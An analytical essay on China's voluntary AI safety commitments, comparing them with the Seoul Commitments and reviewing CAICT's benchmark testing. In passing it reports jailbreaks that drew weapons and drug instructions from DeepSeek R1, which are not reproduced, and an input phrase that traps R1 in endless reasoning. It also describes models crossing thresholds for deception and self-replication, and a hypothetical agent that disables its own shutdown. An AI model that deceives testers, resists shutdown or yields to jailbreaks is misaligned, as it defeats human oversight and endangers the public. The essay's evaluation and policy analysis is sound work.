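The preamble attributes the launch to members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), with CAICT leading the work. In Chinese, CnAISDA is called a research "network" (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) rather than an association. At the conference, Yu presented the text with representatives of several institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another research body under MIIT.

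CnAISDA launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Besides these four institutions, its founding members are Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. None of the founding members signed the 2024 commitments. The "we" of the preamble therefore changed from companies making promises about their own products to universities, laboratories and think tanks promoting promises for companies to keep. The first commitment still refers to safety work "within the enterprise", a phrase that fits companies better than universities.

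*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition that mainly represents China in international discussions of AI. CnAISDA leaves model testing to its members, whereas Britain's AI safety institute tests models itself. The network structure also meant the government didn't have to choose one institution over its rivals. CnAISDA's leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

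That October, the same researchers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Its relationship with the government was still partly unclear, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission had told the Shanghai session that the founders had government support.

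CnAISDA had so few resources that it could hardly check whether 22 companies were keeping their promises. CAICT would have to do that, and it said it would work with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification.

CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, so its leaders were aware of frontier risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped present the 2025 commitments, published a risk framework with Concordia AI at the same conference. This framework has red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception by AI and self-replication. The drafters therefore had a detailed Chinese model for setting limits. They may have left such limits out because a wide range of companies had to agree on the text, or because CAICT wanted to keep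 the promises close to the ones companies had already made.

CnAISDA continued to work on frontier risk in July 2026, when it organised a closed workshop in Shanghai on AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). In his opening remarks, Yao identified three major kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. The first two are the frontier risks that the commitments cover only vaguely, but his remarks don't add to what the companies promised.

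### Did DeepSeek stay away from a second round?

Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If they are right, DeepSeek, one of China's most capable developers, may have been reluctant to repeat the promises it had made seven months earlier.

A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, saying the 2025 text was a plan for the alliance's follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

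The CAICT release names institutions that launched the text, but it doesn't name any company as a signatory or mention a signing. DeepSeek's absence is therefore no more conspicuous than Alibaba's or Tencent's. CAICT says it will put the new version into practice with "the signatory companies" (签署企业), which most naturally means those that had signed the 2024 commitments.

"Work plan" is still a poor description of the text. It has no schedule and assigns no tasks, and its preamble presents the commitments as a code of conduct already in force. The release also doesn't announce that companies could sign the commitments later.

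CAICT's website gives further reason to doubt that DeepSeek had withdrawn. Concordia AI says the five new signatories joined the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek. But the site's summaries of company practice cover the six commitments from 2024, so a company's place on the list shows that it endorsed the original text, but not necessarily the new wording on misuse.

Elmgren and colleagues may know something that isn't public, since their earlier paper on CnAISDA drew on dozens of interviews, but their article doesn't list the companies that took part in the supposed second round. On the public evidence, DeepSeek signed in 2024, and there is no good reason to think it refused to sign in 2025.

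### A separate pledge on agents in 2026

CAICT and the alliance don't appear to have issued a new edition of the commitments in 2026. Instead, CAICT joined Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance's Douyin and others in a pledge on AI agents. Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) ("Huawei, Tencent and others among 20 institutions to release a self-discipline pledge on AI agents") reports that they released it on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

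The pledge brings back a subject that the companies' general commitments had dropped in 2025. Its eight measures include risk assessment, monitoring and a mechanism to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally (异常熔断). The organisations want to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or even behaving uncontrollably (行为失控). They also promise to leave users final control over important matters.

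A cut-off mechanism is a more definite response to loss of control than anything in the earlier commitments. But the pledge attributes uncontrolled behaviour to technical defects or outside attacks, so a model that pursued the wrong goal without any obvious malfunction might not trigger the mechanism, particularly if it could hide what it was doing. Zaobao's account doesn't mention a common standard for what counts as abnormal behaviour.

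### Would either version stop a dangerous launch?

The four questions give slightly different answers for the two versions of the general commitments.

| Question | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a frontier risk named? | Loss of control, loosely, as "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in high-risk scenarios, without any mention of weapons |
| Does it have its own category? | No, it appears beside bias and discrimination | Partly, since misuse has its own sentence in the sixth commitment |
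| Is there a way to measure it? | Only red-teaming in general | Only red-teaming in general |
| Does a result require action? | Only under the company's own procedures | There is a general duty to prevent misuse, with no trigger |

If a signatory's testers discovered, a week before launch, that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the 2024 text would require the company to follow its own risk-handling procedures and tell the public about potential risks. If those procedures allowed it, the company could launch the model without clearly breaking any of the six promises.

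The 2025 version would make that harder to defend, because the company has also promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. Releasing the model without any new safeguard would probably break that promise. But the company could add a filter, decide for itself that the filter was good enough and launch on schedule.

Suppose the testers find an agent that disables its own shutdown command. Under the 2024 text, the company would have had to assess this as an "uncontrollable element" and share its research with the public. Under the 2025 text, it could handle the problem through its ordinary internal risk procedures and keep the finding to itself.

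## How do these promises differ from the Seoul Commitments?

In May 2024, seven months before the Chinese companies signed their commitments, sixteen companies from several countries made similar voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul. They promised to set limits in advance on how dangerous a model could be, and to hold back any model they couldn't keep within those limits. The Chinese commitments include no such promise, which is the most important difference between the two.

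### What the Seoul text requires

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), better known as the Seoul Commitments, apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. They promised to:

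1. assess a model's risks across its life cycle, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them;
3. explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds;
4. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can do this;
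5. publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, but it must explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. China has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so a Chinese company would find it hard to justify a threshold that allowed a model to help with either kind of weapon.

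The Seoul text refers only to "severe risks", without naming any weapon or mentioning loss of control. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a separate statement by ministers at the summit gave two examples: AI helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI evading human oversight. The European Union and 27 countries agreed to that statement, but China did not.

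The Seoul text is vaguer about the danger than CAICT's Risk Governance Report, which names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the Seoul text is stronger on measurement and action, because companies must set a threshold and base a decision on it.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that the Seoul Commitments had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and didn't bind competitors who stayed away. Companies may also withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree that outweighs the public benefit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would have to add regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

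| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra priorities for large ones |
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle | Across the life cycle |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | A "realistic" risk baseline |
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, before each release or update |
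| If the risk is too high | Don't develop or deploy the model | Follow the company's own procedures |
| Publication | A safety framework, by a deadline | Safety measures, abilities, limits and possible risks, with no deadline |
| Training data | No promise | Detect poisoning, keep data accurate |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests, emergency plan |
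| Open-source release | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

### A weapons finding under both texts

Suppose a company has signed both texts. Shortly before it releases a new model, its testers find that the model gives untrained people real help in making a chemical weapon.

Under the Seoul text, the company should already have published a threshold to compare with this finding. If the threshold is "meaningful help for a novice with a chemical weapon", the model has reached it. The company must then apply safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or restricting who can use it, and assess the risk that remains. It can release the model if that risk is below the threshold, but must hold the model back and stop developing it if it can't get the risk that low. It should also give trusted parties, including its own government where appropriate, the details that are too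 sensitive to publish.

A determined company could still evade the commitment. It judges the remaining risk itself, and the text allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, so it could raise the threshold. But it would have to explain the change publicly, and anyone could compare the new threshold with the old one.

Under the Chinese text, the company would compare the finding with its own risk baseline, which could measure almost anything. Suppose the baseline requires safe answers to 95 percent of 2,000 test questions, of which 20 are about chemical weapons. If the model failed all 20 questions about the danger its testers found but passed the rest, it would score 99 percent and still meet the baseline.

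The duty to prevent misuse, which the July 2025 version added, would still apply. But neither version rules out releasing a model, even one that falls below the baseline.

Both texts leave the decision to the company. The Seoul text makes it harder for the company to choose what is convenient, because it must commit publicly before it knows the test result or what a delay would cost.

### What the Chinese text adds

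Singer notes that the Chinese commitments are more comprehensive on data and infrastructure security. The Seoul text does not cover training data, and its security promises are mainly about model weights, the parameters set during training.

The Chinese promises are useful to customers, but the Seoul promise on weights matters more for frontier risk, because someone who stole them could remove the developer's safeguards. Good infrastructure security would probably protect the weights too.

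The Chinese text also has a clause on open-source release, which the Seoul Commitments lack. The Seoul thresholds presumably apply to open models too, since publishing a model's weights is one way of deploying it. But only the Chinese text treats open release as needing its own safety measures, though it defines them loosely.

Fu Ying, the former diplomat associated with CnAISDA, defended open models in February 2025 in response to a warning from Bengio. According to Singer and colleagues, she accepted that such models may be more vulnerable to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to detect. This is a good argument about flaws that a developer can fix in the next version, but it doesn't help with the chemical weapon, because people could keep using the old version. For that case, companies would need both the Chinese commitments' attention to open release and a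 Seoul threshold that they apply before publishing the weights.

### How much of the wording comes from Seoul?

Singer believes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. His evidence is that the promises are similar and the language is sometimes identical.

Some of the wording is similar. The Seoul signatories promise to report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the China AI Industry Alliance text lists capabilities, applicable fields and limitations. The Seoul signatories also promise to use AI for "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese companies for society's "most pressing challenges". The similarity doesn't come from the translation, since the Chinese text of July 2025, reproduced in full by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), has the same three items on transparency.

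But the Chinese text most closely matches a list of eight "current best practices" in the introduction to the Seoul text, rather than the Seoul promises on thresholds. Four of the eight have clear counterparts in the Chinese text: red-teaming, reporting on models, safety research and using AI for major challenges. The Chinese text has no promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, or to label AI-generated content, probably because Chinese law already required labels. American companies had made most of the eight promises at the White House in July 2023, so the wording could have come from there instead.

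Other parts, such as risk evaluation and outside supervision, were already in the alliance's draft pledge of 2019, which New America translated.

Only the Seoul text mentions severe threats, so Singer also overstates the similarity when he writes that companies promise in both texts to red-team for them.

Singer is still probably right that the drafters used the Seoul text. CAICT mentioned the Seoul thresholds in its Risk Governance Report, published the same month as the Chinese commitments, so the drafters almost certainly chose to leave the thresholds out.

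### Why are the red lines missing?

Singer's explanation is that China wants AI to strengthen its economy. The government's crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic had lasting effects, and officials didn't want to appear to over-regulate again. Red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

This explanation fits other decisions from the period. Singer and colleagues report that the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft and gave development and safety equal emphasis. But it doesn't fully account for the omission, because companies would have set their own thresholds under a voluntary text. Zhipu had also accepted the Seoul Commitments seven months earlier, so a Chinese company could evidently agree to red lines.

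Another possible explanation is that China mainly wanted a place in international discussions. Singer and colleagues think this was the government's main motive for backing CnAISDA. If that motive also influenced the commitments, a text resembling the Seoul one would have been enough, without companies having to accept Seoul's most demanding promise.

Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests why China might want its own text. Some Chinese experts feared that Western safety institutes were standardising model tests among themselves and excluding China, which might then feel it had to create separate standards. This could explain why China has a domestic pledge, but not why the pledge lacks thresholds, since China could have set its own thresholds.

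The range of signatories may also help explain why the Chinese commitments don't include thresholds. The signatories include telecommunications operators and a security company, and a threshold for help with biological weapons would have little relevance to a company that mostly runs a mobile network. Still, the commitments could have limited thresholds to the most capable models, just as the Seoul text covers only frontier models.

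### Which Chinese companies signed both?

Three Chinese companies have signed both texts:

| Company | Signed the Seoul text | Signed the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | By 7 February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | By 7 February 2025 | December 2024 |

Singer says that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that most companies' absence didn't necessarily mean they weren't interested. He hoped more would sign at the Paris summit. Ten days after his article appeared, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. According to Geopolitechs, the organisers did not announce this publicly.

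The total has been 20 since then. In June 2026, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of its last update. The other 19 signatories of the Chinese text, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, had therefore not joined. Alibaba and Tencent were, however, investors in both Zhipu and MiniMax, which had accepted the Seoul thresholds.

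The next round of international commitments was no better a test of their views. In February 2026, leading AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). These cover data on how people use AI in the economy and tests in different languages and cultures, not severe risks. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven organisations among the signatories, none of them Chinese. TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which took place in the week of Chinese New Year.

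### Convergence or a borrowed form?

Singer argues more broadly that the two texts show American and Chinese companies converging on AI safety. He suggests that China often launches a domestic initiative before joining a similar international one, because an idea needs a domestic basis to last. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

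MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, signing the Chinese text first and the Seoul text about six weeks later. Zhipu signed them in the opposite order, and no other Chinese company had signed both by June 2026. Five months after his article, Singer and his colleagues wrote more cautiously of a "possible alignment" of the two sets of commitments. They said it remained to be seen whether CAICT and the alliance could use theirs to harmonise international standards.

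If the companies are moving toward the substance of the Seoul text, later Chinese commitments and company policies should include published risk thresholds and conditions for withholding a model. If the drafters borrowed only the form, companies might set up more safety teams and publish more about their tests without accepting any new limits on which models they release.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to share details of their safety work by 15 March 2025 and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is the best early evidence of convergence, because both documents link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs, which is the approach set out for companies in the Seoul text. But CAICT asked for information such as team structures, test datasets and risk evaluation methods, and Concordia AI doesn't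 mention a request for thresholds.

Later evidence suggests that the Chinese commitments borrowed the form of the Seoul Commitments more than their substance. The July 2025 revision still let companies choose their own baseline and added no promise to hold back a dangerous model. In January 2026, CAICT described the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete "specified tests" (指定测试) before release. The Seoul text doesn't specify any tests, and CAICT's description omits the thresholds it had mentioned in 2024. The three companies that signed both texts had the clearest reason to publish thresholds, but Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of them had fulfilled the Seoul promises.

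The same article gives a better example of convergence from outside the industry pledge. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks in 2025, it used Inspect, the British safety institute's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in the risks it studied and the methods it used. This work shows that Chinese researchers can adopt the substance of foreign safety practice, but it doesn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to withholding a dangerous model.

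## What do CAICT and the alliance test models for?

CAICT and AIIA mostly test whether a model produces forbidden content, whether a prompt can trick it into doing so, and how often it gets facts wrong. In 2025 they also tested how coding models respond to malicious requests. None of their published results covered below measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon, deceive its testers, copy itself or resist shutdown.

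A test is better evidence of priorities than a paragraph in a research report, because it takes staff, money and the cooperation of companies.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. In April 2024, CAICT and AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark, which is part of CAICT's evaluation platform, Fangsheng. More than 30 organisations have helped to build the benchmark.

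The benchmark originally covered three areas: content that crosses "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线), data security, and social ethics. CAICT divides these into more than 30 types of risk. The red lines limit what a model may say, unlike those in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which limit what a model may be able to do.

According to CAICT, the benchmark has more than a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. A large test bank helps check whether a model refuses the same request in many different wordings, but its size doesn't help with risks that none of the items cover.

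CAICT reports results as rates, such as the share of answers that contain harmful content, or as grades of risk. Its January 2026 report gives no pass mark for either.

In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five dimensions: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier" (前沿). The frontier dimension is the most promising sign that the benchmark might come to cover severe risks, but CAICT presents the new framework in a diagram and doesn't explain in the accompanying text what that dimension tests. The word "frontier" is equally vague in the companies' sixth commitment.

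### Five rounds of tests

| Round | What CAICT tested | What it published or planned to publish |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Content, data security and ethics | First results, on 10 April |
| Last quarter of 2024 | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection | Scores for nine multimodal models and seven language models, without company names |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination | Results on 8 May 2025 |
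| July 2025 | Safety of coding models | Risk grades for 15 models from three companies |
| June and July 2026 | Products in five categories | Certificates and results |

This is a partial list, since CAICT was publishing new results every quarter by mid-2025. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding compared the benchmark with two other Chinese safety benchmarks and found that it was the only one updated regularly. SuperCLUE-Safety had not added any models since January 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University had not updated Flames, their test of whether models share human values, since December 2023.

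CAICT generally doesn't say which company's model got which score. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but customers can't use the results to avoid an unsafe model, and no one can check whether a company that promised to test its models later released one that scored badly.

Ding first thought the benchmark's scope was shrinking, because the early 2025 results covered only hallucination. He had missed the detailed tests of coding models, and later corrected himself. His correction is fair about coding. But the original benchmark also had questions about whether AI might turn against people, and he doesn't mention any such questions in the later rounds.

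### Asking a model whether it wants power

These questions are the closest the benchmark has come to testing for loss of control. Concordia AI describes them as questions about AI "consciousness", including whether a model shows anti-human inclinations. CAICT evidently had this risk in mind, since its July 2024 report on Fangsheng prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about AI taking over.

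Ding translates another item in this group as "appeal for power", while *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has "appeals for rights". The discrepancy may arise because the Chinese words for "power" (权力) and "rights" (权利) sound identical and differ by one character. The difference matters because a chatbot's request for power is closer to the danger that worries Hinton than a request for legal rights, which is a claim about the chatbot's own status.

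Either way, the test measures what a model writes about itself, which is poor evidence of what it would do. A harmless model might write that it wants to rule the world because it learned from science fiction. A model that sought power and could hide it would give the reassuring answer and pass. The shutdown experiments that CAICT cited in January 2026 are much more informative, because the researchers recorded what the models did.

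### Coding models

The July 2025 round covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated two of the models high risk (the top grade), nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

CAICT describes how it built a test set for coding models, probably the one it used in this round. It took pieces of code from open-source projects, turned them into risky samples, and applied prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 common programming tasks and 13 attack methods.

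This is the closest thing CAICT has to a test for cyberattacks, and the results are reason for concern about these models' safeguards. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the models could do. A weak model that obeys every malicious request but writes code that doesn't run could get a worse grade than a strong model that usually refuses but could break into a hospital's network when it complies.

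ChinAI doesn't report any consequence for the two high-risk models, such as a delay or a repeat test.

### Reasoning models

CAICT and Ant Group tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its written reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. They called this a "new type of content security risk", presumably because a filter that checks only the final answer would miss it.

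CAICT and Ant Group looked for sensitive material, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure deception. This work differs from the monitoring for deception that CAICT described in January 2026.

CAICT also reported that attacks designed to elicit harmful content raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200 percent, which means the rate tripled. ChinAI's account doesn't name the model or give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 20 percent to 60 percent.

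CAICT's November 2025 report also includes a finding by Peking University researchers that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could send R1 into a chain of reasoning it couldn't end. Random garbled characters sometimes had the same effect. An attacker could use this to waste a company's computing power, but the operator could still switch the model off, so it isn't loss of control in the narrow sense.

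### Hallucination and legal knowledge

CAICT distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model's answer conflicts with the facts, and testers can check it against reliable sources or a bank of standard answers. In the other, the answer conflicts with the user's request or with earlier parts of the conversation.

In one CAICT test, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time, and their rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT puts the rate above 30 percent for multimodal models, which also handle material such as images.

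CAICT has worked with Alibaba and Nanjing University on a related test of factual knowledge, *Chinese SafetyQA*, which has about 2,000 short questions on Chinese law, policy and ethics. In the paper, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's safety depends closely on how accurate its knowledge is.

Fewer hallucinations make a chatbot that gives legal advice safer, but they can increase frontier risk. A model that invents chemical reactions is less useful to a student, and also to a poisoner. If its developer cuts the hallucination rate, the model becomes more useful to both, so a better score on this kind of safety test could come with a greater danger of misuse.

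### Certificates for 2026

CAICT planned to issue certificates for the 2026 assessments and publicise the results. ChinAI gives one example from each of the five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI smartphones |
| "AI-empowered" safety and security | Automation of safety and security with agents |
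| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

Two of these are probably less relevant to frontier risk than they sound. The name of the fourth category suggests that the agents do security work for a company, in which case the test would measure how useful they are, not how dangerous. The last example, which Ding finds especially interesting, would be relevant to loss of control if it measured how much programming an AI can do without people. But "autonomy" in Chinese technology policy often means that a company or country has developed something itself, so CAICT may only be measuring how much of the code is home-grown.

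*Chinese AISI Counterparts* says companies likely take part in CAICT's evaluations partly because a good score helps them sell their products. This incentive gives CAICT a steady supply of models to test, but it also favours tests that customers care about, which probably don't include tests for weapons knowledge.

### Are there any tests for dangerous capabilities?

The benchmark includes questions about hazardous chemicals, but according to Concordia AI, it classes them as violations of the law. They appear to test whether a model gives an illegal answer, not whether the answer would work.

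CAICT's January 2026 report gives no results from its own tests for biological or chemical capability, deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. ChinAI's accounts of the test rounds from 2024 to 2026 don't mention any either. In late 2024, CAICT and AIIA held workshops on agent safety, including cyberattacks by agents, and announced plans for norms for assessing it, but the published rounds show no test of an agent's ability to attack.

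CAICT may have run unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities. It knows that such tests exist. In its January report, it describes AIIA's benchmark as a test of content security but credits tests of dangerous capability thresholds to foreign organisations such as METR, an American group that evaluates models for their developers.

The gap more likely exists because Chinese regulation creates demand for content tests. Companies need them to register a public chatbot, and regulators also check the model themselves. An early draft of the TC260 document that lists the risks to test for also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard that followed left them out. Companies therefore have no comparable need for a weapons test.

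### Why a refusal doesn't measure a capability

Suppose testers ask two models how to make a chemical weapon. A small model answers with a recipe that would never work, while a second model understands the chemistry very well but refuses. On a content test, the first model fails and the second passes, although the second could do far more harm if someone got past its refusal.

An attacker might do that by splitting the request into innocent-looking questions, or by retraining the model if its weights are public.

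To measure the capability, testers would have to remove the model's refusals or work around them, then have chemists judge whether its answers were correct and complete. They could also compare how well untrained people plan the task with and without the model's help. Nobody would need to make the weapon, but the work takes experts and time, and a bank of a million prompts can't replace it.

Tests of capability and tests of safeguards are both useful, and evaluators can report them separately. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, does this for a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security was mixed. The capability finding matters more in the long run because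 GLM-5.2's weights are public. A single risk grade, like those CAICT gave Zhipu's earlier models, would not separate capability from safeguards.

### The Shanghai evaluations

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a very different set of tests in July 2025, the same month as CAICT's test of coding models. They evaluated Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step forward for China, where little earlier work had covered AI deception or the spread of weapons knowledge. They still consider the field much less mature in China than in the United States and Britain.

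The evaluators also decided in advance what should follow from each result. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. If it crosses a "yellow line", the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. CAICT grades coding models on a similar scale, with four levels from controllable to high, but ChinAI's account doesn't connect these grades to any such decision.

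No model crossed a red line in the Shanghai tests, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. On biological and chemical risks, the evaluators couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said they needed more detailed tests to be sure.

Government-backed tests for frontier risk are still unusual in China. At the end of 2024, Concordia AI had more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations in its database and counted at least three government-backed institutions that had published benchmarks or evaluations on frontier safety. It describes AIIA's projects as mostly about ordinary content security, with some frontier topics. That seems right, if a little generous, since the frontier topics it mentions are the questions about consciousness and hazardous chemicals.

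More benchmarks won't necessarily fill the gap. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under MIIT, has been recruiting companies to build one, arguing that existing frameworks don't meet complex safety needs. But BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* gives data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns behind the new benchmark, and CAICT already tests for hallucination. CAICT could add more by borrowing from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a fellow member of CnAISDA, which has tested models for the dangers that CAICT's published rounds leave out.

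## Have the companies kept their promises?

### The disclosures of July 2025

The website that CAICT and the alliance launched in July 2025 has brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI described them as "relatively generic" and found no detailed information about individual companies.

Readers therefore can't tell which company did what. By then 22 companies had signed six commitments each, so a complete account would cover 132 individual commitments. A list of 43 practices may show how a company could keep its commitments, but it doesn't show that Baidu or DeepSeek did. The reader who disputed Elmgren and colleagues' claim about DeepSeek's absence says DeepSeek was among the companies that reported, but gives no details.

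There is no sign that anyone had checked the answers. CAICT says in its release on CnAISDA's 2025 framework that foreign experts at the Shanghai conference highly praised the companies' efforts, but it mentions testing and verification only as a next step.

Disclosure came seven months after signing, which the same reader cites in the companies' defence. That is reasonably quick, since the Seoul signatories had almost nine months to publish their safety frameworks. But each Seoul signatory had committed to publishing a document under its own name, which outsiders could compare with the company's later conduct.

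### Safety teams and open models

Most of the large developers probably have the safety team that the first commitment requires. Alibaba divides safety work between its Qwen model team and a company-wide security team, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades nine AI companies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has some procedures for responding to incidents and managing threats from internal use of its models.

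The institute still found no clear governance structure at Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek, and no public channel for whistleblowers. DeepSeek says it is developing internal systems for managing risk, according to the news site Arab48. Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Bao Chenfu chairs Baidu's security technology committee, but his title doesn't show whether he can stop a launch. Independent reviewers have written much less about Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax than about the other three.

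The commitment also requires a risk baseline, but none of these accounts mentions a published one.

The evidence on open models is more worrying. In December 2025, China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cited a figure from DeepSeek's own technical papers. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its restrictions, worked up to three times as often on DeepSeek's model as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says it solved the problem with a "risk control system".

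China Media Project tested R1 on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably active, and got the model to give instructions for producing anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers. The jailbreak took about five minutes, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute needed up to seven hours to jailbreak some of the models it tested. China Media Project says the instructions were accurate, but it is a media research group, so its judgement of the chemistry is weaker evidence than a chemist's would be.

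If the system runs on DeepSeek's servers, it doesn't protect copies that other people download, so it hardly seems like the "appropriate" measure the companies promised for open models.

### Testing before release

The second commitment requires red-teaming before every release or update. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

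SemiAnalysis counted results on subjects such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities. It excluded general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

The figure of 3.6 percent is a poor measure of whether the companies kept their promise, for several reasons:

- The companies promised to test their models, not to publish the results.
- The count starts years before they signed, and two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, weren't among the signatories.
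- SemiAnalysis didn't extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. If a company published tests of its best model and released nine smaller versions without separate results, it would score 10 percent.
- The total includes 116 research models as well as 741 models for products, according to Arab48.

SemiAnalysis itself warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, and gives no comparable figure for American developers.

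The paper also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how the paper counted versions. The Chinese commitments don't specifically require such tests, so this isn't a breach, but the public can't tell whether the developers checked for the most serious dangers before launch.

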